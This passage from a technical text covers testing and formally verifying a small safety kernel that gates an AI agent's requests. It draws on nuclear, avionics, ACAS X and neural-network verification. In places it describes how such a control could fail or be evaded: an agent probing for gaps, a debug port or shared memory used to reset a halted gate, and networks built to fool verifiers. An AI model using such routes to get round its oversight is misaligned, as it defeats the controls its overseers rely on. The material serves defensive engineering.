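The same approach works for the example gate. The 2^20 cases already include its two bits of state, so 2^20 tests are enough if the test program can set the state before each request and read it afterwards. The tests don't need to cover sequences of requests, because if the gate gives the right answer and moves to the right next state in every case, it also handles every sequence correctly, by the same kind of induction as in the traffic-light proof.

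Testing is much harder if the tester can only send requests and see the answers. Each request has 18 bits, so a sequence of three has 54, and there are about 18 quadrillion such sequences. At a billion sequences a second, trying them all takes about 208 days, and trying all sequences of four takes about 150,000 years. Even then, the tests might miss a bug that appears only on the fifth request.

In 1978 the computer scientist Tsun Chow published a way to avoid most of these sequences, now known as the W-method. The tester must be able to reset the device to its starting state. The specification must have a finite number of states, n, that a tester can tell apart by their answers. The example gate has three, because the halted state and the unused value both refuse everything and lead to the halted state. For the gate, the method works like this:

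1. Find a way to reach each state. After a reset, the gate is normal. An unapproved irreversible request makes it restricted, and an alarm halts it.
2. From each state, try each of the 2^18 = 262,144 possible requests. This gives 786,432 transitions to check, each with its own reset.
3. After each transition, find out which state the gate is in by asking for an approved payment of 400 and then an approved payment of 90. A normal gate permits both, a restricted one permits only the second, and a halted one refuses both.

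If the device has no more states than the specification, a complete test takes about 786,000 sequences of at most four requests each. A computer can run them in a few milliseconds.

But a faulty device may have extra states. Imagine a gate that counts requests and permits everything after the thousandth. It passes every test of four requests, and a longer test can always be defeated by a longer count. Chow's method therefore needs an upper bound, m, on the number of states in the device. Between the second and third steps, the tester inserts every possible sequence of up to m − n further requests. In symbols, the set of tests is

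P · (X^0 ∪ X^1 ∪ … ∪ X^(m−n)) · W,

where P contains the sequences from the first two steps, X^k contains all sequences of k requests, and W contains the sequences that identify the state. A device that passes all of these tests and has at most m states gives the same answers as the specification for every sequence of any length.

The two bits in the example gate can hold four states, so m − n is 1. The test then has about 206 billion sequences and takes about 16 minutes. One more bit of memory would allow eight states and raise the number of sequences to about 10^33, too many for any computer to run.

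Someone has to inspect the code or the circuit to establish a bound on how much the device can remember, because the tests can't provide one. This is hard for a program on an ordinary computer, where leftover data in memory can affect later results. This difficulty is a good reason to let the test program read and write the state, and to keep the state in one place where an inspector can see all of it. Setting the state directly is also the only way to test the unused value, since no sequence of requests reaches it in a correct gate.

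### The nuclear regulator's criterion

Nuclear plants install several copies of important safety equipment so that one can fail without harm. If every copy runs the same software, though, they can all fail together, as Ariane 5's two units did. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows its reviewers to set this concern aside if tests show that the developers have found and corrected every hidden design defect. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) contains the criteria. The tests should cover:

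- every combination of inputs, and every sequence of them
- every path that the program can take through its logic
- every transition between operating modes
- the whole range of any analogue input, such as a temperature, including defined values above and below the range

The applicant has to establish the correct outputs in advance and check every output in every case. The tested system must also represent the installed one accurately enough to guarantee that both perform the same functions.

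These criteria guide reviewers but do not bind applicants, who can offer other evidence. The usual alternative to full testing is diversity, in which differently designed systems do the same job, so that one bug is unlikely to disable them all. In the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, which concerns the previous revision, the staff agreed that diversity and full testing were the only design attributes they had approved for this purpose. Diversity is expensive, so a practical way to test every case would be valuable to the industry.

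No device with a state can meet a literal requirement to test every sequence of inputs, because a sequence can be any length. The builders of the example gate could probably satisfy the requirement's purpose by testing all 2^20 cases and adding the argument by induction, but they would then be relying on a short proof as well as on tests.

Software reads an analogue input as a number from a converter, and a 12-bit converter can produce only 4,096 different numbers. Engineers can test the software with all of them and then examine the converter separately. In 2020 the consulting firm Nuclear Automation Engineering objected to a draft on the grounds that an analogue range contains infinitely many points, which is true of the voltage on the wire but not of the numbers the software receives.

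The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Thomas and Scarola examined an earlier version of the criterion in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2018), a report for Idaho National Laboratory. That version already required tests of every combination of inputs and every sequence of device states. They found that full testing had never proved practical, even for a small digital device. At least one industry project had considered full testing but dropped the idea because there were too many cases.

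One pressure sensor, for example, calculates the pressure from two raw 24-bit readings, which have 2^48 possible combinations. On the test equipment that researchers later built for this sensor, each test took about 0.4 seconds. At that pace, testing every combination would take about 3.6 million years, even without the sensor's calibration values. The example gate would take about five days. It is small by the standards of nuclear equipment, so the finding about small devices doesn't apply to it.

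### Testing combinations of a few factors

Thomas and Scarola proposed research into whether engineers could reduce the number of cases, since many combinations make no difference to the device's critical functions. Carl Elks and his group at Virginia Commonwealth University took this up and described their plan in *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (Elks, Deloglos and colleagues, 2018). In bounded exhaustive testing, engineers choose a few representative values for each input and then systematically cover the combinations of those values.

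The method relies on work by Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who studied how many factors have to coincide to trigger a software failure. *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) summarises the data. In a database distributed by NASA, one factor was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Combinations of at most two factors accounted for 93%, and combinations of at most three for 98%. In the applications that NIST examined, the share approached 100% at six factors. If no failure needs more than six factors, tests that cover every combination of values for every set of six factors will trigger them all.

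Such a set can be small because each test covers many combinations at once. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, but four tests cover every combination of values for every pair of inputs: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. In general, if there are n inputs with v values each, and the tests have to cover every combination of values for any t inputs, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t log n. It therefore rises slowly as inputs are added, and much faster as v or t increases.

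The four tests above never try yes-yes-yes. If the program fails only when all three inputs are "yes", they miss the bug.

Elks and colleagues applied the method to their own pressure sensor, whose software had run for years in a drone's autopilot. They tested two functions, one that calculates the pressure from the raw readings and one that smooths out noise. For each input they chose between four and seven values, such as the largest and smallest possible, zero and a typical reading. A program from NIST generated the combinations, and the tests ran on the physical device.

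| Factors covered | Tests of pressure function | Tests of smoothing function | Failures in smoothing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 48 | 6 |
| 3 | 76 | 316 | 40 |
| 4 | 285 | 1,608 | 219 |
| 5 | 870 | 7,776 | 1,921 |
| 6 | 2,411 | (only five inputs) | |

These 13,411 tests revealed three defects. The smoothing function did not guard against division by zero or numbers too large for the format, and the pressure function accepted readings outside the valid range. All three defects appeared in the smallest sets of tests, and the larger sets produced more failures with the same causes.

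This is good evidence that the method finds bugs, since nobody had planted these. It is much weaker evidence on the researchers' other question, whether the method can match exhaustive testing. The 7,776 tests of the smoothing function cover every combination of six values for five inputs (6^5). But each input is a 32-bit number, so the function has 2^160 possible input combinations, or about 10^48. If it misbehaves only when the pressure is near 1,000, and none of the six pressure values is near 1,000, testing every combination of the chosen values won't reveal the bug.

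Measuring how many bugs the method misses requires planting known bugs in the code. The group had prepared about 42 faulty versions for this but had not yet tested them when it published these results. In a later paper, the group (Jayakumar, Kuhn and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the automated method covers the interactions between inputs economically and systematically. That claim is reasonable, but it falls short of the NRC's criterion.

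The tests also executed every statement and branch in both functions, but this shows little about the smoothing function. It performs the same few calculations every time, without any branches, so a single test executes all of it. The NRC's demand to cover every logic path adds nothing beyond that one test, because the function's bugs depend entirely on the numbers in those calculations.

Even in the example gate, a simple bug can involve four factors. With the "below 100" slip, the gate goes wrong only when it is restricted, the alarm is off, the amount is exactly 100, and the request has approval or doesn't need it. Tests that cover every combination of values for any three factors would find this bug only by chance. Tests that do the same for any four factors will find it if the amounts include 100. This takes at least 1,536 tests if the tester chooses six amounts and keeps every value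 of the other fields. That is far fewer than a million, but a million tests take only a millisecond in software.

Kuhn's data are also a limited guide for a safety kernel because they describe accidental bugs that people noticed. A bug that needs seven factors to coincide is less likely to be noticed. Someone who hides a fault on purpose can make it depend on any number of factors, and an agent that searches for gaps may find one even if such gaps are rare in ordinary software.

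### Testing by statistics

Another fallback is to run the system for a long time under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. This doesn't require listing any cases, so it works for systems of any size, but supporting a strong claim takes a lot of testing.

Civil aviation uses a target of about 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is

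e^(−λt).

At the target failure rate of λ = 10^-9 per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in t = 10^9 hours is e^(-λt) = e^-1, or about 37%. A test therefore has to run for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without a failure to support the target. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below the target takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 525 years.

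Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published this argument in 1993 and concluded that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by such testing. They also rejected a popular alternative, in which several teams write separate versions of the program and the system uses the majority output. The calculated reliability is high if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do would again take an impractical amount of testing.

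Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what we can infer from a clean record. Suppose we know nothing about λ beforehand and treat all its values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t / (t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so after ten years without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of ten more is 50%.

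Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. To show with 99% confidence that a shutdown system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 emergencies, engineers need to run about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. That may be practical, provided the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

A kernel like the example gate can also run much faster in tests than in service. If it receives 1,000 requests an hour, a rate of 10^-9 failures an hour is one failure in 10^12 requests, which a computer can run in about 17 minutes. But the result holds only if the test requests occur in the same proportions as real ones. Nobody knows what an AI agent will request, and the proportions change completely if the agent starts looking for a weakness. A fault that ordinary traffic would trigger once in a thousand years might then appear on the first day. The full test does not depend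 on these proportions, because it includes every request the agent might make.

### Where the expected answers come from

Even a test of every possible case can miss a bug if the expected answers are wrong. Testers call the source of these answers an oracle. Gladman and colleagues used the GNU MPFR library as their oracle for mathematical functions, because it can calculate the same functions to many more digits, but no such library exists for a company's payment rules.

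Elks and colleagues report struggling with this part of their study. They wrote a second version of each calculation from the requirements and ran it after each test. When the smoothing function divided by zero, the second version produced the same meaningless result because it had no guard against this either. The testing software marked these cases as failures anyway.

The pressure function was more troublesome. Its raw readings can't validly exceed 16,777,215, so the researchers included a reading of 16,777,216 and expected those tests to fail. They all passed, because both versions of the function calculated the same pressure from the invalid reading. The researchers found the defect only because the passes surprised them, and it could be missed in a run of a million tests, where nobody looks at the passes.

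For the example gate, two people can reduce this risk if one writes the gate from the list of conditions and the other turns the eight rows of the table into a reference. If one of them forgets the tier 3 rule, the comparison will show 12,288 differences in the normal state alone. If both think that "at most 100" excludes 100, the comparison will show no differences. The gate would then permit 112,400 cases instead of 112,500, so a third person who has worked out the right number by hand could catch the error.

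### The tested device and the installed one

A full test also relies on the installed device behaving like the tested one. Gladman and colleagues found that two devices can behave differently even when they run the same software. Some mathematical libraries contain several versions of a function and select one based on the processor. An identical program can also give different results on Intel and AMD processors because the two companies implement certain instructions differently. Compiling the same source code with different settings can change the results as well. The safest course is to test the exact machine code that will run in service, on the same model of processor.

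Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that if the NRC's criterion covers manufacturing defects as well as design defects, even a simple device needs a full test of every unit that leaves the factory. For a kernel with a million cases, this is a practical precaution, at least in software, where the test takes a moment and can run again after every update. It would still not catch a fault that develops later, such as a memory cell that wears out.

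Each case usually runs only once, so the result is reliable only if the kernel will give the same answer next time. It won't always do so if the answer depends on something the tester has not counted as an input or a state, such as the time of day or the contents of memory that the program forgot to clear. Answers can also be right but late. Elks and colleagues note that in a device that controls machinery, a correct value at the wrong moment can still cause trouble, and comparing values won't detect it.

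The test equipment can make the tested gate different from the installed one. Elks and colleagues read and wrote the sensor's memory through a debugging port on its processor, and the example gate needs something similar so that testers can set its state. If the builders leave that port in the installed gate, anyone who gains access to it can change "halted" to "normal". If they disable it, the installed gate differs slightly from the one they tested. To deal with this, they can run the full test first, disable the port, and then test the gate again from the outside with Chow's method. If each of the 786,000 sequences took 0.4 seconds, as the sensor's tests did, this second test would take about four days. The builders would still have to show, by inspecting the design, that disabling the port had not given the gate any new states.

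## Proving decision logic: methods and results from avionics

Testing the gate on every possible case soon takes too long as the gate grows. A proof can cover the same cases without running the gate, by reasoning about its rule as a formula. Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers have used such methods on real products since the early 2000s, so there is now a record of which errors the methods catch and which they miss.

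### The gate as a formula

Suppose the gate stores its state in two bits, H and R. Normal is 00, restricted is 01, halted is 10, and the unused value is 11, so H is true whenever the gate is halted or holds the unused value. Let A mean that the alarm is on, P that a human has approved the request, I that the action is irreversible, T that the resource is in tier 3, and M that the amount is over 100. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the gate permits a request exactly when this formula is true:

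¬H ∧ ¬A ∧ (P ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬T)) ∧ (¬R ∨ ¬M)

To prove that a halted gate never permits a request, we look for a counterexample, a case in which H is true and the gate still permits the request. We add "H ∧" to the front of the formula and give the result to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver finds the formula unsatisfiable because it now requires both H and ¬H. The gate therefore refuses the request in all 524,288 cases in which H is true, and the solver needed only one of the 20 bits to prove it.

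Now suppose the programmer misplaces a bracket, so that approval overrides the halted state:

¬A ∧ (P ∨ (¬H ∧ ¬I ∧ ¬T)) ∧ (¬R ∨ ¬M)

This formula is satisfiable with "H ∧" in front. The solver returns values that make it true, such as a halted gate, no alarm and an approved request. A tester can then try that case on the real gate.

The formula has to come from the program, because a proof about a formula written from the specification shows only that the specification has the property. A tool translates the program's code into one formula, an engineer turns the table into another, and the solver looks for a case in which the two give different results. If there isn't one, the gate has no implementation bugs. A full test gives the same conclusion by running the real program, while the proof relies on the translation.

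A solver guesses the value of one bit and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it undoes the guess and records the combination of values that caused the contradiction, so that it never tries that combination again. This usually rules out huge numbers of cases at once. But no known method is fast for every formula, and a solver sometimes runs out of time, leaving the question unanswered. Many solvers can also write out their reasoning in steps that a small separate program can check, so the solver doesn't have to be part of the trusted base.

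### Sequences of any length

Once halted, the gate must also stay halted. According to the table, the new value of H after a request is H ∨ A, since the gate halts if it was already halted or if the alarm is on. In a counterexample, H would be true before the request and false after it, which gives H ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬A. This is also unsatisfiable, so one request can't release a halted gate, and by induction, neither can any number of requests. Chow's method needed a limit on how much the device could store. Here the formula sets that limit, provided the translation has captured everything the gate stores.

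This simple approach fails to prove some true statements. Suppose the gate with a 32-bit running total permits a payment only if the stored total plus the amount is at most 1,000, and then stores the sum. We want to prove that a permitted payment never lowers the total. The solver reports a counterexample in which the stored total is 4,294,967,000 and the amount is 400. The sum is too large for 32 bits, so it wraps around to 104. The gate then permits the payment and lowers the stored total to 104.

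A working gate can never store such a total, but the solver checked one request in isolation, so it didn't rule that total out. The remedy is to first prove a second statement, that the stored total is at most 1,000. This holds at the start, when the total is zero, and every request preserves it because the gate stores only sums that have passed the check. The sum is then never more than 1,000 + 1,023 = 2,023, so it can't wrap around, and the original statement follows. A solver can prove both statements in a fraction of a second, although they cover 2^52 cases. Engineers call the extra statement an inductive invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof. If a memory fault changed the total to a huge number, this invariant would no longer hold, and the sum could wrap around.

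### Model checking

Researchers in the United States and France independently developed model checking in 1981. It often removes the need to find an invariant by hand, because the checker visits every reachable state. In its simplest form, the checker begins with the starting state, works out which states can follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. For the example gate, it stops after finding three states.

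Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, demonstrate the method on the controls of a microwave oven. They used a model checker to test whether the door is always closed while the oven is cooking. It returned a counterexample in which someone starts the oven with one step of cooking time left, then opens the door, and the oven keeps cooking. Two rules applied, one suspending cooking because the door was open and the other counting down the time, and the design gave priority to the countdown. With more time on the clock, the oven would have kept cooking with the door open until the time ran out. After the engineers swapped the priorities, the checker confirmed that the door is closed during cooking in every reachable state. The first description of the example gate had the same kind of conflict, between the alarm and an unapproved irreversible request.

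Even this oven has about 9.8 million states, because it has three modes, three on-off inputs and two counters that run from 0 to 639 (3 × 8 × 640 × 640 = 9,830,400). A few more counters would make it impossible to list every state. Engineers call this the state explosion problem.

Symbolic model checkers handle large numbers of states by storing a description of a set of states instead of a list. A common form is the binary decision diagram, which tests one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. To decide whether a 32-bit number is below some limit, a diagram needs at most 32 tests, while a list might need billions of entries. Using these diagrams, Miller and colleagues analysed models with more than 10^120 reachable states. The diagrams usually stay small for on-off logic and simple comparisons, but they become enormous for multiplication. Other model checkers use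 solvers and induction and can handle infinitely many states, but their users may have to supply invariants like the one for the running total.

### Results at Rockwell Collins

Miller and colleagues worked at Rockwell Collins, an American avionics manufacturer, and at the University of Minnesota. Avionics engineers often draw control logic as diagrams in tools such as Simulink, which can generate code from them. The two organisations built software that translates these diagrams into the input languages of several model checkers. Improvements to this translation cut the time for one check from over 29 hours to less than a second.

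The largest case was the Window Manager of a cockpit display system, which decides what information appears on which of the pilots' screens. If a component fails, the Window Manager must choose the most critical information and find a working source and screen for it. The design had 16,117 basic blocks in five parts, which the engineers could analyse separately. The largest part had 1.5 × 10^37 reachable states, which would take about 5 × 10^20 years to check at a billion a second. The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors. The errors were in early versions of the design, so later reviews and tests would probably have caught some of them.

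A second study, for the US Air Force, compared model checking with testing. Two teams independently examined part of the flight software that Lockheed Martin had written for an unmanned aircraft. This part managed redundant components, and its largest piece had 6 × 10^13 states. The model-checking team derived 62 properties from the requirements and found 12 errors, while the testing team found none.

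This result favours model checking, but by less than the score suggests. The testers spent only about half as much time, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the testing was not comprehensive. Three of the 12 errors came from requirements that the programmers had not yet implemented, one was redundant, and two led to changes in the requirements. Lockheed Martin rated the other six too minor to affect flight safety. The type of error is more persuasive evidence. Many of the errors appeared only when several failures occurred in a particular order or almost at the same moment, and testers rarely think to try such combinations.

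The method worked less well on arithmetic. A later phase of the study examined the software that uses dozens of floating-point numbers to calculate commands for the aircraft's six control surfaces. The available solver couldn't handle floating-point numbers, so the team replaced them with less precise fixed-point numbers. They found five errors, which they could confirm in the original design. But a failure to find errors in the fixed-point version didn't prove that the original had none.

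Miller and colleagues also knew of no good way to tell whether a set of properties is complete. A full table like the example gate's would settle the question, but few systems are small enough for one.

### Proof in place of tests at Airbus

While the proofs at Rockwell Collins were about designs, Airbus applied proof directly to C code. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how the company had used a tool called Caveat since 2002 to prove that individual C functions meet their detailed requirements. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that these proofs replaced the traditional tests of individual functions in a critical application for the A380 airliner.

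Caveat starts from what must be true after a function has run and works backwards through the code to what must be true before it. Suppose the total must be at most 1,000 after the line "total = total + amount". Then total + amount must be at most 1,000 before the line runs. If the programmer has put the line inside the check "if total + amount is at most 1,000", the proof succeeds. If the check is only "if total is at most 1,000", a total of 900 and an amount of 200 would pass it and give 1,100, so the proof fails and the programmer has to find out why.

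These proofs covered one function at a time. When a function calls another, Caveat uses a simplified stand-in for the called function, so the proof can miss errors caused by the calling function's programmer misunderstanding what the called function does. Airbus was working on proofs for groups of functions, but Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program meets all its requirements.

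Whole programs could be checked for a narrower kind of property. Astrée, an analyser developed by French researchers, is designed to prove that a C program never divides by zero, reads outside an array or produces a number too large for its format. The failed conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 was an error of this kind. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée could analyse programs of 500,000 lines. At the time, Airbus was still evaluating it for future projects.

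Astrée can handle such large programs because it uses cautious approximations. Suppose it records only that x and y are each between 0 and 10, and the program divides by x − y + 1. Based on those ranges, the divisor could be anything from −9 to 11, so Astrée must warn about a possible division by zero. If an earlier line always sets y equal to x, the divisor is always 1 and the warning is a false alarm. However, the approximations never hide a real error of the kinds Astrée checks for. Astrée's developers reduced the false alarms almost to zero by tailoring it to one family of flight-control programs, so other kinds of code may produce more.

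Two other tools calculated safe upper limits on how long each task could run and how much memory it could use for temporary data. The limit on running time addresses the risk that a correct answer arrives too late.

Airbus continued to test its software. Its engineers develop the flight-control computers and their software together, almost from scratch, for each new aircraft, and running the software on the new computers also reveals hardware faults, which a proof about C code can't do. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that replacing some tests with proofs was cost-effective at both Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, mainly because it saved time on work they had to repeat after each change. Most of these accounts come from people who developed or promoted the methods, but Airbus's continued investment is a different kind of evidence. In 2018, after more than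 a decade, its engineers were still extending their use of formal techniques.

### What certification accepts

Regulators in the United States and Europe judge airliner software largely by the standard DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. It lists objectives for each stage of development, with stricter ones for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Under the older version, developers generally had to show by testing that the finished program met its requirements. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets developers meet some of the standard's objectives by proof.

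Under the supplement, developers must write the requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary.

Unlike a test of the compiled program, a proof about source code also leaves the compiler's work unchecked. Developers therefore have to show that the compiled program keeps the properties they proved. They can do this with a compiler proved correct, or with a tool that compares the source and the compiled program after each compilation.

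The standard also requires completeness. For the most critical software, tests must exercise the code thoroughly, which includes showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The example gate's permission formula has seven conditions, and eight well-chosen tests can show this for all of them. If those tests use only the amounts 50 and 400, they will miss the "below 100" slip. A proof covers every amount, but only for the properties someone has written down, so developers who use proof instead must show that their properties account for everything the code does. Airbus persuaded the authorities of this for its proofs of single functions, using further proofs and reviews. It had not yet found an equivalent argument for groups of functions.

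The authorities also have to accept the proof tool. Under DO-178B, Airbus qualified Caveat by running it on a representative set of cases and checking that it gave the expected results, so official confidence in these proofs rested partly on testing.

### A collision-avoidance table

Aviation's closest counterpart to the example gate may be ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned to replace the one on today's large airliners. It uses a few measurements of two aircraft to choose whether to give the pilot no instruction or one of a small set, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".

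The advice comes from a table calculated in advance. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. An optimisation program then scored each instruction in each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the nearest situations in the table, interpolates between them and picks the instruction with the best score.

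In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined when this advice is safe. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In their model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot does the same, except when following the advice to climb or descend, which they do with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

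Suppose the other aircraft is in level flight at a horizontal distance r and a height h above the pilot's starting height, and the two are approaching at speed v. Let y(t) be the smallest height the pilot can have gained after t seconds of obeying an instruction to climb. The instruction is safe if, at every time t,

|r − vt| > 500 or h < y(t) − 100.

At every moment, the aircraft must be far enough apart horizontally, or the pilot must be more than 100 feet above the other aircraft. If both start level at the same height and the pilot immediately starts accelerating towards a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the instruction is safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,940 feet apart when the pilot receives it. The researchers derived general formulas for these safe regions, including versions in which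 the pilot reacts late, and produced a machine-checked proof that following the advice within them never leads to a collision in the model.

They then compared the table with the formulas at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. The proof made this full test feasible, because the formulas let them check each point with simple arithmetic instead of considering infinitely many possible flight paths from it.

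Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, they found about 15 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. At these points the table's advice was not provably safe, but another instruction would have been. The remaining 97.7% includes situations in which no instruction could guarantee safety, so it is not the share of safe advice.

In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. One is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other is 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would cross altitudes and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory to the climbing pilot is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the other aircraft keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 70 feet of each other. The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the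 aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it.

Even if someone had proved that the ACAS X code always looks up the right entries, interpolates correctly and reports the instruction with the best score, the system would still tell the pilot not to climb, because the table itself was the specification. Jeannin and colleagues found the problem by comparing the table with a separate account of what makes advice safe. A company could check the example gate in a similar way, by comparing its list of irreversible actions with a separate record of which actions people have managed to undo.

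Many of the 15 billion counterexamples may be harmless in practice. In the model, the pilot follows one instruction indefinitely, while the real system can correct its advice a second later. In other respects the analysis was not strict enough. It left out turns, aircraft with their own collision-avoidance systems, and corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. It also covered only the grid points, and the best instruction between two points can be one that is best at neither. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 8 at both. Halfway between the points, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 8, so the system chooses "level off".

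Jeannin and colleagues suggested several ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X. One was to check each instruction in flight, just before the pilot receives it, and replace any unsafe instruction with a safe one if one exists. That check would work like a safety kernel. Its guarantee would depend on the model of how aircraft and pilots behave, but not on the table being right.

### Small neural networks

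The version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five instructions. Its 300 internal units each calculate a weighted sum of earlier values and replace the result with zero if it is negative.

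The arithmetic in such a network is simple enough to make proof possible, even though nobody can read the network like a table. If we know which units are at zero and which are passing on their sum, the network reduces to linear equations, for which fast methods exist. Suppose a network has one input x and two units, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, we can split the problem into two cases. The output is x if x is positive or zero, and −x if x is negative. Neither can exceed 1, so no counterexample exists.

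With 300 units, there are up to 2^300 such combinations, or about 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their program, Reluplex, first lets units break their rule, then repairs them one by one, and splits the problem only when the same unit keeps needing repair. It also calculates limits on each unit's sum, which often show that the unit can be in only one of its two conditions. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without further splits.

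Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks but ran out of time on four, after about 110 hours of computing in total. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, and the network's developers planned to retrain it.

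One result shows how hard it is to choose the properties to verify. The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks. The team then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The property had been too strict, and one that was too lenient could have hidden a real fault.

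Each property also concerns a single piece of advice, whereas a collision depends on a series of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists this cumulative effect among the main obstacles to verifying such systems. Even if all ten properties held, they would not prove that the aircraft stay apart.

The tools have improved much since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Larger networks remain difficult. On 200 problems about image classifiers with millions of parameters, the best program solved 80%. Most of these problems ask only whether tiny changes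 to one image can change the network's answer, which is a far weaker property than always classifying images correctly.

The verification programs can be wrong too. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the program in fourth place gave 94 such answers. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they can detect a false claim of proof only if another program finds a counterexample. In the long term, they want to require each program to produce a proof that others can check, as many satisfiability solvers already do.

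### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most of these programs prove statements about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The installed network rounds its results, so the order of its calculations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts before adding 1, the answer is 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order can change from one run to the next.

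For an honestly trained network, such differences are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal, but an attacker can make them matter much more. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave differently as a result. A verifier can correctly prove the ideal version of such a network safe while the installed version gives wrong answers. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A proof about the ideal network is therefore weak protection if its supplier might be hostile.

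Whole-number arithmetic avoids this gap, because sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order as long as they fit the format. The example gate uses only whole numbers, so it doesn't have the problem. Engineers could also limit a small network to few enough possible inputs that they could test them all. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs had only 256 possible values, one network would have 2^40 input combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A thousand processors, each running a network a million times a second, could test all 45 networks in about 14 hours. This would test the installed arithmetic directly, although 256 values may be too few for a measurement like distance.

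Verified networks might also help with the encoder. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses small networks that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers suggest that such networks could screen inputs to larger language systems. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers every list in a box around the lists for a known sentence and its rewordings. But nobody has proved anything about the language model, and a new wording of the same request may fall outside the box.

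## Proving the code of an operating-system kernel

Suppose a solver has proved that the example gate's program matches its table. The gate has to keep its state in the computer's memory, and on an ordinary computer it shares that memory with the AI agent's program and many others. If one of these programs can write to the right address, it can change "halted" to "normal" without sending the gate a request. It could also replace the gate's instructions with others that permit everything. The proof would still be valid for the original program, but the computer would no longer be running that program.

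The operating system is supposed to prevent this. Its core, the operating-system kernel, runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and devices, and it controls which addresses each program can use. The gate is a safety kernel, but it runs on top of the operating-system kernel as an ordinary program, so a bug anywhere in that larger kernel can expose the gate.

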